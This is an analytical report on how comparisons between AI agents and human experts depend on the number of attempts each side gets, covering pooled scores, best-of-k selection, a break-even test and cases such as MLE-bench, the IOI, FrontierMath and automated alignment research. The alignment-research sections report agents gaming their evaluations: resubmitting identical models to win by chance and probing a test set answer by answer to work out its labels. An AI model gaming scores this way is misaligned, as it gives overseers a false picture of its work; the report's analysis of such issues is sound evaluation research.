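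Pooled human scores are useful for checking that puzzles can be solved. If nobody solves a puzzle, it may be broken, but if two strangers solve it independently, it must have an answer that people can find. *H-ARC* (2024) used this argument for ARC-AGI-1. About ten people recruited online tried each puzzle, and 98.8% of the puzzles were solved by at least one person, which is strong evidence that the puzzles are solvable. But *H-ARC* also suggests the best human performance as a goal for AI, by analogy with chess and Go. This turns a check on the puzzles into a standard that perhaps no single participant met.

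Chollet and colleagues handled a pooled machine score more carefully. In the first ARC contest, in 2020, the best program solved 20% of the private puzzles, but 49% were solved by at least one program. They concluded that about half of the puzzles were open to brute-force search, not that AI could do half of them, and they designed ARC-AGI-2 to resist such search. Both pooled scores are best read as descriptions of the puzzles, and the 66% is the better guide to what people can do.

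*ARCANA* (2026), a newer set of 200 puzzles about analogies, reports both kinds of human score. Participants averaged 69%, and 96% of the puzzles were solved by at least two people. *ARCANA* kept the eight puzzles that fewer than two people solved, including one that depends on Kepler's second law of planetary motion, which only one of six participants knew. If six people each had a 69% chance on every puzzle, at least two of them would solve a given puzzle about 99% of the time. The 96% therefore mostly follows from the average and the number of participants. A model that averaged 69% could score about the same over six runs if its runs differed as much as six people do.

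### Competing with a leaderboard

*MLE-bench* (2024) turns 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests, into tasks for agents and places each agent's result on the original human leaderboard. Agents win bronze, silver or gold medals by clearing the same cut-offs as the human teams, and these cut-offs depend on how many teams took part.

The human side of this comparison is selected twice. Each team could try many approaches before choosing its final entries, and only the best teams then reach the medal cut-off. An agent that wins no medal may still have done better than most teams. *MLE-bench* describes its headline measure, the share of attempts that win any medal, as deliberately demanding. Only nine people had ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle contests.

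The opposite rule compares the agent with a typical team. In *The FM Agent* (2025), an agent beat the median human entry on 51.56% of the tasks. A team of average ability would do so about half the time, so this agent was roughly level with a typical entrant. The medal rule would count a result just above the median as a failure.

Kaggle also partly corrects for noise. During a contest, teams see their scores on a public leaderboard, but the final ranking uses a private one based on different data. *MLE-bench* uses the private leaderboard because entries sometimes overfit the public one. A team that picked its entry for a lucky public score loses that advantage in the final ranking. But private scores contain errors too, and the medal cut-off comes from the highest of many such scores, so an agent with a single entry has to beat a cut-off that is slightly too high.

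Studies that compare agents with each other on *MLE-bench* face the same problem. *EurekAgent* (2026) tested its agent once on each of seven contests and won medals in six. For rivals with several runs, it used the upper end of their published range. This favors the rivals, so selection doesn't explain the agent's lead, although with only seven contests, one medal changes the medal rate by 14 percentage points. *Praxist* (2026) did not compare its results with the public table of *MLE-bench* scores because that table averages several runs made under different conditions.

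### The best agent run against a published solution

The other form of one-sided selection favors the agents. *ResearchGym* takes five papers that won awards or special recognition at conferences in 2025, removes the new method from each paper's code, and asks an agent to invent its own. The published method is the human reference. An agent built on GPT-5 made three runs on each task, and *ResearchGym* reports the agent's score as a fraction of the reference score.

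The average run scored 0.39, and the best of three averaged 0.76. Both conditions for best-of-k hold here, because the agent can call the grader at any time and each run has its own sealed environment. Even so, the two figures give very different impressions of how close the agent came to the human researchers.

On one task, whether the agent beat the researchers' published method depends on whether its best run or its average is reported. The task is to explain the predictions of a model that works with data over time, such as sensor readings. The best of the agent's three runs scored 1.07, higher than the published method, but its average was 0.64, well below it. The best run was 27% better than the published method on one measure and 13% worse on the other.

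The scale makes the best-of-three figure look more impressive than it is. Unlike on RE-Bench, 0 isn't the starting solution's score. *ResearchGym* gives the agent older methods to improve on, which already do nearly as well as the new ones. Going by the published results, an agent that submitted the strongest older method unchanged would average about 0.95. Only one of the 15 runs beat the older methods, and that run also beat the published method.

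The human references are also heavily selected. *ResearchGym* started from 1,387 papers that conferences had singled out, and researchers rarely publish ideas that didn't work. Comparing an average agent run with a prize-winning method therefore favors the humans. The fairest counterpart to an average agent run would be the average result of researchers who spent the same time on the same problem, but *ResearchGym* has no such data.

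Comparing one model's average with another's best-of-several score can also be misleading. OpenAI's Codex agent with the later GPT-5.2-Codex averaged 0.62, apparently from one run per task. This looks like a decline from GPT-5's best-of-three score of 0.76, but it is well above GPT-5's average of 0.39. The average is the better match, although Codex also had twice the time and money. All of these models date from 2025.

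### Fifty submissions or ten thousand?

The rules of the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, let each contestant submit up to 50 programs per problem and keep the highest score on each part of the problem. People and machines can therefore both take the best of 50 attempts and see their scores during the contest.

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how a model called o1-ioi took part in the 2024 contest, with ten hours for six problems. It wrote thousands of programs per problem and used its own tests and a learned scoring function to decide which 50 to submit. It scored 213 points out of 600, which put it at the 49th percentile. OpenAI then worked out what other rules would have given:

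| Submissions per problem | Score |
|---|---|
| 50, chosen at random | 156 |
| 50, chosen by the system | 213 |
| 10,000 | 362 |

The gold medal threshold was about 360. The model therefore performed like an average contestant under the contest's rules but reached gold when allowed 200 times as many submissions. It could write programs good enough for gold, but its selection method often failed to pick them. That method gained 57 points over random choice, a little more than a quarter of the 206 points that perfect selection could have added.

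Giving the human contestants 10,000 submissions too would hardly change their scores, because nobody can write thousands of programs in ten hours. Even under the limit of 50, o1-ioi could discard thousands of drafts before submitting, so the same submission limit doesn't give both sides the same number of tries.

OpenAI's next model, o3, reached a gold-medal score on the same problems without the looser rule. It scored 395.64 under the contest's own limit of 50 submissions per problem, while the previous model's result under that limit was average. For each problem, o3 generated 1,024 programs, and OpenAI submitted the 50 on which it had done the most computation. OpenAI tested o3 after the contest but checked that the problems were not in the model's training data.

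Later work has mostly kept to limits like the contest's. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) submits at most 50 programs per problem. It groups programs that behave alike, ranks the groups, and submits one program from each in turn. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports a gold-level score of 439.28 on the 2025 contest, using up to 50 rounds of 40 candidate programs. However, it allows 50 rounds for each part of a problem, while the contest allows 50 submissions for the whole problem, so the limits may differ.

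*Nemotron-Cascade 2* also solved ten of the twelve problems from the 2025 world finals of the ICPC, a contest for university teams. Two of the ten took more than 100 submissions each, so the model would have solved eight with a limit of 100.

### One benchmark, four verdicts

Both people and models have pooled and ordinary scores on FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a contest at MIT in which about forty strong mathematics students and specialists formed eight teams. Each team had 4.5 hours for 23 problems and could use the internet but not generative AI.

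In one run, OpenAI's o4-mini solved five problems (22%), slightly more than the average team, which solved between four and five (19%). It was slightly behind the best team, which solved six, and well behind the eight teams combined, which solved eight different problems (35%).

Epoch AI pooled the teams' results because the harder problems covered four areas of mathematics and no team had a specialist in all of them, so the team average probably understates what a well-chosen team could do. But Epoch AI also recognized that pooling gave people about eight attempts while o4-mini had one. It estimated human performance on these problems at around 20–30%, between the team average and the pooled score.

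Epoch AI didn't report eight runs of o4-mini on the contest problems, but its later tests of GPT-5 on the wider benchmark suggest how much eight runs might have helped. GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in one run and 43% in at least one of eight. The same proportional gain would have raised o4-mini's score to 33%, and the same gain in percentage points would have raised it to 36%. The teams' pooled score was 35%, so people and model would probably have been about level with eight attempts each, although this estimate relies on results from another model and a different mix of problems.

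Giving both sides equal total time leads to a similar answer. Eight teams worked for 36 hours in total, counting each team as one worker. o4-mini took 5 to 20 minutes per problem, so in 36 hours it could have attempted all 23 problems 5 to 19 times. Counting each person's hours separately would allow about five times as many runs.

More runs would eventually stop helping. GPT-5's score rose by 5.4 points when Epoch AI went from one run to two, but by only 1.5 points from 16 to 32. Epoch AI then ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten unsolved problems, and it solved none of them. Adding other models brings limited variety. On the contest problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same five as o4-mini. The human teams differed more, which is one reason pooling helped them so much.

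Epoch AI has also estimated both kinds of score for the whole benchmark. It adjusted the contest results for difficulty, which gave 30% for the average team and 52% for the pool. For models in October 2025, the best single run scored 29%, and 57% of the problems had been solved at least once in 127 runs of various models. Epoch AI used the 57% to judge what models might soon solve reliably, and did not compare it with people. Setting the figures against each other shows how much such a comparison would depend on the rule:

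| | Best single model run (29%) | Any run of any model (57%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average team (30%) | About level | Models ahead by 27 points |
| Any of the eight teams (52%) | People ahead by 23 points | Models ahead by 5 points |

Either side looks nearly twice as good when only it gets a pooled score, but the gap is small when both get the same kind of score. The five-point lead in the last cell is also unfair, because the models had 127 runs and the people had eight teams.

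The human estimates are uncertain. Epoch AI noticed that the same adjustment would give o4-mini 37% on the full benchmark, but its measured score was 19%. The problems were also less reliable than Epoch AI believed at the time. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) describes an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

Models have since far exceeded these scores. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of the corrected problems in the hardest tier, which was not part of the 2025 contest. When a model solves nearly every problem in one run, a second run can add almost nothing to its score.

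## Do recent claims that agents match or beat experts survive equal attempts?

Suppose an agent scores 1.0 on a task where experts average 0.64. How impressive this is depends on how much the experts' scores vary. If they vary a lot, a few more expert attempts would probably produce a 1.0 too. The *break-even test* measures how many expert attempts it would take for their expected best score to equal the agent's score.

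### How many expert attempts would match the agent?

On a bell curve, the expected best of k expert attempts is the experts' mean plus e_k SDs, with e_k as before. Setting this equal to the agent's score gives

e_k = (agent's score − experts' mean) / experts' SD.

The right-hand side is the agent's lead, measured in the experts' SDs. If the SD is 0.36, as in the invented pooling example, an agent that scores 1.0 leads by exactly one SD. For four attempts, e_k is 1.03, so the best of about four experts would match the agent.

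| Agent's score | Lead in expert SDs | Expert attempts needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.17 | fewer than 2 |
| 0.84 | 0.56 | about 2 |
| 1.00 | 1 | about 4 |
| 1.36 | 2 | about 27 |
| 1.72 | 3 | about 440 |
| 2.08 | 4 | about 18,500 |

Very large leads survive equal attempts because the number of expert attempts needed to match a lead grows so quickly with its size. Nobody will collect 18,500 expert attempts, so it hardly matters if the true number is half or twice that. The bell curve is also a poor guide that far from the average, so such figures mean little more than that a match would take more attempts than anyone will make.

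A lead of one SD is fragile because four expert attempts are enough to match it, and real studies collect that many. The lead is also hard to measure, since the average of ten expert attempts has a standard error of 0.11. If the true average is 0.11 higher than measured, two or three attempts are enough to match the agent. If it is 0.11 lower, six or seven are needed.

Whether a claim survives depends on both the break-even number and the number of attempts behind the agent's score. If the agent's score of 1.0 is the best of sixteen half-hour runs, the claim fails at equal attempts, because the best score among sixteen experts would average about 1.28. The claim survives at equal total time, because the agent used eight hours and four experts would need 32 hours to match it. If the agent averages 1.0 on single runs, it leads when each side gets one attempt. It also keeps its lead with more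 attempts, unless its scores vary a good deal less than the experts' do.

A single expert who learned nothing between attempts would need about 17 attempts to match the agent, because one person's scores vary less (an SD of 0.20 in the same example).

Sometimes a source gives only the share of people that the agent beat. The test then needs no bell curve. As with pooled percentiles, an agent that beats a share q of single attempts beats the best of k with probability q^k, which falls to one half when

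k = ln 0.5 / ln q.

An agent that beats 75% of expert attempts has about an even chance of beating the best attempt from two or three experts. An agent that beats 90% has an even chance against the best of about seven, and one that beats 99% has an even chance against the best of 69.

Tristan, an engineer who works on low-level code for AI chips, says Claude Opus 4.5 did better than most humans on a take-home test that Anthropic used to give job applicants. The test was to speed up a program for a simulated processor, and Claude cut it from 147,734 cycles to 1,487. "Most" could mean anything from 51% to 99%, so the break-even number could be anywhere from one to 69.

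### 52 times faster, against four

A much larger lead comes from a test that Anthropic runs on every model it releases. The model has to speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible, and the code must still pass the same correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52x by April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

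Anthropic doesn't give the number or length of the model's runs. "Averaged" is clear enough for Opus 4, but "was achieving" could describe either an average or a best run. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a third-party summary of the model's system card, lists the same 52x without saying which it is. Anthropic also doesn't say how many people tried the task, and "would need" may mean that the 4x is an estimate.

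The lead is large enough to survive most of this uncertainty. Speedups multiply, so it makes sense to measure their spread as a factor. Suppose human attempts center on 4x and one SD is a factor of two, so that attempts one SD from the center reach 2x or 8x. The model's result is 13 times the human one, or 3.7 SDs higher, and matching it would take more than 5,000 human attempts. If one SD is a factor of three, which is a very wide spread, matching it would take about 60 attempts.

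Now suppose Anthropic did pick the best of a hundred runs. If the model's runs also vary by a factor of two, the best would be nearly six times faster than a typical one. A typical run would then reach about 9x, more than double the human figure, so Mythos Preview would probably win with one attempt each.

The objection that people might do better with more time is stronger than the objection that they might do better with more attempts. Anthropic reports how long a person needs to reach 4x, but not what the same person would reach after a week. The RE-Bench experts were still improving at eight hours, and there is no reason to think that people stop at 4x here.

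Anthropic itself warns against reading much into the size of the speedup, because it depends on how slow the starting code is. On the take-home test, Opus 4.5's result is 99 times faster than the original program, but only 12.5 times faster than the 18,532-cycle code that Anthropic gave applicants when it shortened the test to two hours. A faster starting point would shrink the 52x and the 4x by the same factor, though, so the ratio of 13 between the two finished programs would stay the same.

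A year earlier, choosing the better of two runs could have reversed the result. Opus 4 averaged 3x, slightly behind the person's 4x. If its runs varied by a factor of two, the better of two would have reached about 4.4x, and an evaluator who reported only that run could have claimed that the model had overtaken people.

### 150 scored methods against four ideas

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) compared agents and people on a more open-ended problem. The task is to train a small language model out of a bad tendency, such as deception or telling users what they want to hear. A method's score on each of three to five safety tests is the fraction of the gap it closes between the untrained model and a perfect result. The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method scores zero if it fails to improve the model's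 result on even one test. Methods that clearly damage the model's general abilities don't count.

For each tendency, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They could see every method's score and read each other's results, and typically produced about 150 scored methods. Twenty-eight researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety, contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten tendencies. They had up to eight hours per idea and could use AI assistants to find papers and write the idea up. They submitted a written plan for Chen and colleagues to carry out, and never saw a score or had a chance to revise.

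The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven tendencies. Both sides therefore had their best result picked, by the same score, but the agents' came from about 150 methods and the humans' from about four. (A chart at the front of the paper is less even, since it sets the agents' best ideas against the average human one.)

A result of seven out of seven sounds decisive, but it would be likely even if the agents' methods were no better than the human ideas. Suppose that all of them come from the same distribution. With 150 agent methods and 4.3 human ideas per tendency, the best one belongs to the agents with probability

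150 / (150 + 4.3) = 0.97,

and the agents take all seven places with probability 0.97^7, or about 82%.

The agents' speed doesn't rule this out either. They passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. If they produced methods at a steady pace over the full 48 hours, they had produced about 20 by then. Under the same assumption of equal quality, they would need about 16 on average to pass it. Both figures are rough. The agents' scores climbed steadily, so their later methods were probably better than a typical one-shot idea, but the win over the human ideas is weak evidence for that by itself.

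Chen and colleagues acknowledge that taking the best of so many noisy evaluations overstates the agents' result. They also decline to treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not iterate. They call the human entries "one-shot ideas" in their list of contributions but leave that qualification out of the abstract.

Some agents exploited the noise on purpose. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, and in 26 of these an agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. One such resubmission reached the top three for its tendency, though none became a reported result.

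An independent test suggests that the final selection added little, because the top method was hardly better than a middling one. Chen and colleagues tested several methods for two of the tendencies by having another model hold conversations designed to provoke the bad behavior. A judge then rated the result from 1 to 10, with lower scores being safer. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the agents' ranking scored 5.4 and the winner scored 5.7. On prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing, the three scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1.

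The agents' top-scoring method lost much of its lead over their other methods on a new test, as it would if part of the lead were luck. But the middling methods kept most of their improvement over the untrained model, so the agents' success doesn't depend on one lucky method. Because there were only four methods for each of two tendencies, Chen and colleagues regard the pattern as a question for further work.

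### Would the people have caught up with feedback?

The agents read each other's results and built on them, so their 150 methods are more like linked tries within one long attempt than 150 separate attempts. Counted that way, the agent team made one attempt and the humans made about four.

Total working time was also less unequal than it appears from the 48 hours. If the 6.4 hours are clock time, five agents had worked a combined 32 hours when they passed the best human idea. The researchers had a similar amount of time, up to 34 hours per tendency, but had not run any experiments.

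This probably hurt the researchers a great deal. On three of the seven tendencies, every human idea either scored zero or failed the check on general abilities. Zeros are easy to get because the score is a geometric mean, so one test without improvement makes the whole score zero. A researcher who saw that four tests had improved and the fifth hadn't would know what to work on next, and might fix it in an afternoon.

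Another experiment by Chen and colleagues comes closer to equal feedback. They started 30 new agent runs from the human ideas, one idea per run, and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well. Chen and colleagues conclude that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. The result is equally consistent with the human ideas being as good a starting point as the agents' own, and the agents' advantage coming from hours of testing and revising. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because the agents were free to drop the human idea after a fair try.

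The evidence therefore supports only the narrow claim that agents able to test their ideas beat people who can't. It is unknown whether the agents would beat the same 28 people if those people had a GPU and a live score. Allowing each side four methods wouldn't answer this unless both sides could also see their results.

### A week of tuning against 800 agent hours

An earlier project, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, did give people time to iterate. The task was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on the correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best score was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days.

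The agents worked for 800 hours in total. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days would have worked 112 hours, about a seventh as much. The tasks also differed, because the people tuned known methods and the agents could invent new ones.

Most of the tuned methods scored around 0.2. With so little spread, the break-even test shows that no realistic number of similar attempts would reach 0.97, which rules out bad luck as the reason for the low human score. But the test assumes that further attempts would resemble the ones already made, so it doesn't show how well the two people would have done if they had spent the week on their own ideas.

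The agents' lead also doesn't depend on their best idea alone. Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' other ideas, which scored between 0.62 and 0.93. Even the lowest score is nearly three times the human result.

A more serious doubt arises because the agents could submit answers to the final test as often as they liked and see the score each time. Some tried many random seeds (the arbitrary starting numbers that make one training run differ from another), kept the model that happened to score best and used it to train the next one. Agents also worked out the correct labels for individual test questions by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions turned their test set into a validation set. The 0.97 is therefore the best result from an unknown number of tries, chosen by their scores on the test itself.

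The remedy is to test the winning ideas on new data, as Wen and colleagues did. The best idea also worked on mathematics and coding problems, while another worked only on mathematics. They then tried one of the leading ideas on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The improvement was half a point, which is within the noise.

Equal attempts alone would probably not reverse the result on the original test, because the scores are so far apart. Equal hours and an equal chance to invent new methods might narrow the gap, but nobody has measured by how much. The agents' success on new mathematics and coding problems suggests that they found a real improvement, though the result on the larger model suggests it may be less useful than a score of 0.97 implies.

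### Picking the moments when people went wrong

An evaluator can also tilt a comparison by choosing which human decisions to include. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which one of its researchers had taken a detour. It showed each model the work up to that point and asked for a next step. Another model, given the session's outcome, judged whether the researcher's step or the tested model's was better. Mythos Preview won 64% of the time, up from 51% for Opus 4.5 a few months earlier.

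Each side made one suggestion per moment, so the number of attempts was equal. But the test included only moments where the person's choice had turned out to be poor. This is also one-sided selection, except that the evaluator kept the person's weaker attempts instead of the agent's best ones. Anthropic says the test isn't a like-for-like comparison and uses it to track progress between models, for which it works well.

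Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been a strong one. There the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If Mythos Preview won at that rate on strong moments and at 64% on detours, it would come out ahead overall only if more than two-thirds of a researcher's decisions were detours:

0.64x + 0.20(1 − x) > 0.5, so x > 0.68.

Most research decisions presumably fall between the two groups, and the test doesn't cover those. The 64% shows that a model can often improve on a researcher's mistakes, which is useful in an assistant, but not that the model has better judgment than the researcher.

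### When a published result stands in for the expert

Some new benchmarks contain no human attempts. On six of its seven tasks, *1GC-7RC* compares agents with results from published papers, but it warns that the experimental conditions differ too much for a direct comparison. Nobody knows how many attempts produced each published result. The agents' five runs per task, each lasting 40 minutes to two hours, are enough to show where picking the best run would change the outcome.

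On forecasting, the published error is 0.375, and lower is better. Claude Opus 4.7 has the best average over five runs, 0.3761 with an SD of 0.0035, so even the best agent falls just short on average. But with that average and SD, at least one of the five runs must be below 0.375, so reporting only the best run would show the agent narrowly beating the published result.

On predicting whether a molecule blocks HIV, the published result beats the agents whether the evaluator uses their average or their best run. The published score is 0.848, where higher is better, and the best agent average is 0.778. The best single run, by Claude Opus 4.6, can't have scored above about 0.81, given the average and standard deviation of that model's runs.

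GPT-5.5 averaged 0.9724 on classifying types of forest, against a published score of 0.969. The lead is only a third of a percentage point, but it is about eleven times the SD of the agent's own runs, so luck in those runs is unlikely to explain it. The break-even number is still unknown because it depends on how much the published method's score would vary if other experts built and tuned it, and we can't estimate that from a single published figure.

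## Which comparison answers which question?

A manager deciding whether to give a job to an agent needs a different comparison from a regulator deciding whether a model could do something dangerous, even when the agent and the experts are the same.

| Question | Comparison | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Can an agent replace one expert on one assignment? | One attempt each | The average attempt, counting failures |
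| What can an organization get from a fixed stock of hours or hardware? | Equal total time | The attempt that the organization itself would have picked |
| Is a result within reach at all? | Best attempts on both sides | The highest scores, with the number of attempts behind them |
| Which is cheaper? | Equal spending | Results after paying for everything, including failures and checking |

### One job, one attempt

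*AppSci-Bench* (2026) comes close to a one-attempt comparison. People and agents question a simulated business user and then build an AI agent for that user's task. Two people attempted each task, with about four hours and help from Claude. *AppSci-Bench* compares each person's score with the average score of three builds by an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent scored below the better of the two people on most tasks, but neither side was consistently ahead.

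But that average covers only successful builds. A client who orders a single build would want failures counted, since that build might not work. *InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents on 12 infrastructure tasks, scores a missing attempt as zero. It also reports the best of three attempts, with a warning that this figure doesn't estimate an unsupervised agent's reliability.

Reliability matters even more when the job comes up repeatedly. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) contrasts pass@k with pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. For c successes in n runs, the estimate is

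pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k).

Suppose eight of an agent's ten runs succeed. Any three of the ten include at least one success, so pass@3 is 100%, but pass^3, the chance that all three succeed, is 56/120, or 47%. The 47% is the relevant figure for an employer who hands over three such jobs without checking the results. By the same measure, an expert who succeeds 60% of the time would get all three right only 22% of the time.

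### Picking with a checker that makes mistakes

An organization with a fixed stock of hours can let an agent make many runs, but then somebody or something has to find a good one. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) models a checker that accepts a good result with probability τ and a bad one with probability f. The user submits one of the accepted results at random, and fails if there are none. If each run is good with probability p and the runs are independent, the chance of success after N runs is

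(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N), where a = τp and s = τp + f(1 − p).

The second factor is the chance that the checker accepts at least one result, and a/s is the chance that an accepted result is good. More runs raise the second factor but leave a/s unchanged, so the chance of ending up with a good accepted result can't exceed a/s.

In the invented example from the start, an agent succeeded in 10% of its half-hour runs and an expert in 60% of eight-hour attempts. With perfect picking, sixteen runs gave the agent 81%. Here is the same agent with a checker that accepts 90% of good runs:

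| Bad runs that the checker accepts | Success with 16 runs | Ceiling with unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78% | 100% |
| 5% | 60% | 67% |
| 10% | 48% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 33% |

A checker that wrongly accepts one bad run in twenty is enough to wipe out the agent's lead at equal total time.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found such a ceiling in practice. They had each model write short programs until one passed a limited set of tests, then checked the accepted programs with a much fuller set. Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often. Some of these models couldn't have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many tries they were given.

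They also calculated how many tries are worthwhile when a wrong program does harm. The best number was often below ten, even if computing were free, because the problems that need many tries are the hard ones, where wrong programs are more likely to pass the checker. The models in this experiment are old, and stronger ones make fewer mistakes, but the ceiling applies to any model whose mistakes can pass the checker.

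### Finding out what is possible

When an ability is dangerous, even a rare success may matter. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that scores at large computing budgets show what well-resourced groups could achieve, while scores at small budgets show what people with few resources could do. A regulator worried about well-resourced groups should look at an agent's best attempt out of many.

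A test of whether agents can achieve something that people can't should use the best human attempts too. *TasteVal* (2026), which measures how well AI systems choose experiments, has at least two experts attempt each task and uses the best result as the human baseline. Like other pooled scores, this baseline is a harsh test of whether an AI system could replace one expert. A system with the same average and spread of scores as the experts would beat the better of two experts only one time in three.

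The best attempt may also score far higher than the others. On one *ResearchGym* task, an agent's best run scored 80.4, while its other two scored about 12 combined.

According to *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), the gap between one attempt and many shows what the current model can do but doesn't do consistently. Further training might make a rare success routine, but the gap doesn't predict how well the model will perform after that training or set a limit on it, so the best score should be treated with caution as a forecast.

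### What does a success cost?

METR's 2026 note comparing measures of ability describes several ways to compare people and agents by cost. One is to find the budget at which they do equally well, as in METR's NanoGPT experiment. If agents do better at every budget, no such point exists, but an evaluator can still divide the amount a person needs to spend to reach a given score by the amount an agent needs.

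For pass/fail tasks, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* divides the total cost of all attempts, including reviewing results and recovering from failures, by the number of successes. Review costs can greatly change the comparison. In the invented example, suppose an agent run costs $10 and an expert attempt costs $1,200. Each success then costs $100 from the agent and $2,000 from the expert. If somebody also spends an hour checking each attempt, at $150 an hour, each success costs $1,600 from the agent and $2,250 from the expert. Review therefore reduces the expert-to-agent cost ratio from 20 to about 1.4.

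The results also have to be usable. METR asked the maintainer of the NanoGPT speedrun which of the agents' changes would be acceptable. Those changes accounted for roughly 60% of Claude Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Counting only them reduces Opus 4.8's gain from about 1.5% to 0.9%, and GPT-5.5's from about 1% to 0.5%. The human records in the comparison had already been through the contest's review.

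### Should cheap repetition count?

Becker argues that agents should get as much labor as they can use, and that on tasks with a live score they could make repeated attempts and select the best without outside help. METR's note on measures of ability likewise treats best-of-k as one way of getting good work out of an agent. On this view, being able to repeat a task easily is as real an advantage for agents as learning from experience is for people. A buyer who wants fast code doesn't care how many versions the seller discarded, and nobody marks an expert down for discarded drafts. Allowing only one run would measure agents under a limit that users don't have to impose.

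This argument is strongest when someone can easily and correctly identify the best run, failed runs leave nothing to repair, and runs differ enough to be worth repeating. Becker's examples of suitable tasks are machine learning experiments that reward trying many cheap options and large software projects that split into parts. He doesn't specify which tasks are unsuitable.

Picking by a live score can still go wrong if the score is noisy. In METR's NanoGPT runs, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR measured their final programs again.

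The opposing view is that best-of-k overstates agents' ability wherever real work doesn't meet Neev Parikh's two conditions, a visible score and an easy way to start again. Much research has no live score. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review, describes work in which judges rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than human researchers' ideas, but less feasible. When experts carried out both sets of ideas, the novelty advantage disappeared and reviewers preferred the finished human projects. Choosing the ideas that looked most novel at the start would therefore probably have led to poor choices. The review also reports that teams of agents performed worse than their best member, which suggests that they can't be relied on to recognize their own best answer.

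A single unchecked run is the right measure for tasks where good results are hard to recognize or failures do lasting damage. It isn't necessarily the right measure for every other task, since agents can write tests for their own work and experts rarely hand in a first draft.

McFadyen and colleagues tested how much a live score affects results. They gave six models up to 999 submissions per attempt on five benchmarks. In one condition, the model received feedback after each submission showing whether it was correct or how much partial credit it had earned. In the other, it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. Repeated submission improved results on every benchmark, but feedback made the most difference on only two, a set of expert-knowledge questions and a set of software engineering tasks.

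They also compared one long attempt with several shorter ones using the same total number of tokens. Splitting the tokens helped most on plain questions and least on tasks where the agent works in an environment that keeps the effects of its actions. The value of repeated attempts therefore varies widely, even among tasks that evaluators can grade automatically. The evaluators could restart all of these tasks, so the results don't cover irreversible failures.

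Most of the dispute is about facts that an evaluator could measure for a given task. The evaluator could give the agent's runs to whoever would choose among them in practice, hide the final scores from them, and count the resources spent choosing as part of what the agent used. If the agent still wins, a user could actually get the advantage that comes from repeated runs. If a failed run would do lasting harm, the evaluator would also have to count that harm against the agent, or allow only one attempt.

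### What published comparisons leave out

Readers often can't tell which comparison a study has made. In *Position*, a conference paper on human baselines, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) drew on research about measurement and AI evaluation to write a checklist, then used it to review 115 published baselines. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and AI reliably, although claims of "super-human" performance are common. They also recommend ways to design, run and report human baselines.

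*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, has a short checklist under which evaluators should describe who the human participants were, how they recruited them and got them to perform well, and how the human test differed from the AI test. The checklist has an item for the number of runs by the model but none for the number of attempts by people. The item on differences between the tests ought to cover unequal numbers of attempts, if the evaluator counts them as a difference.

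Companies may not report even what the STREAM standard requires. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three companies' model reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found noticeable departures.

### The least a report must state

To redo a comparison under another rule, a reader needs at least the following for both people and agents:

- The final score, length and cost of every attempt, including failed and abandoned ones. The length should be the time used as well as the time allowed, and the cost should include labor or model use, hardware and checking.
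- Who made each attempt. For an expert, this means relevant background, the method of recruitment and an anonymous code that links attempts by the same person. For an agent, it means the exact model, scaffold and tools.
- What the person or agent knew and could see during the task, including the deadline, the scoring rule, any live score or other feedback, and any help from AI tools.
- How the evaluator chose the reported attempt, from how many, using which score, and whether anyone measured the winner again.

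With every score, a reader can calculate the average, the best of any smaller number of attempts, and the spread used in the break-even test. With the lengths and costs, the reader can instead compare attempts at equal time or equal money. The codes for individual experts distinguish one person's repeated attempts from attempts by different people. The reader can use the record of what was visible to check whether the participants could have made the evaluator's choice themselves.

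Publishing this much detail is practical, at least for agents. *Evaluation Cards* describes an existing project, Every Eval Ever, that provides a standard format for evaluation run data and a shared repository for the results.

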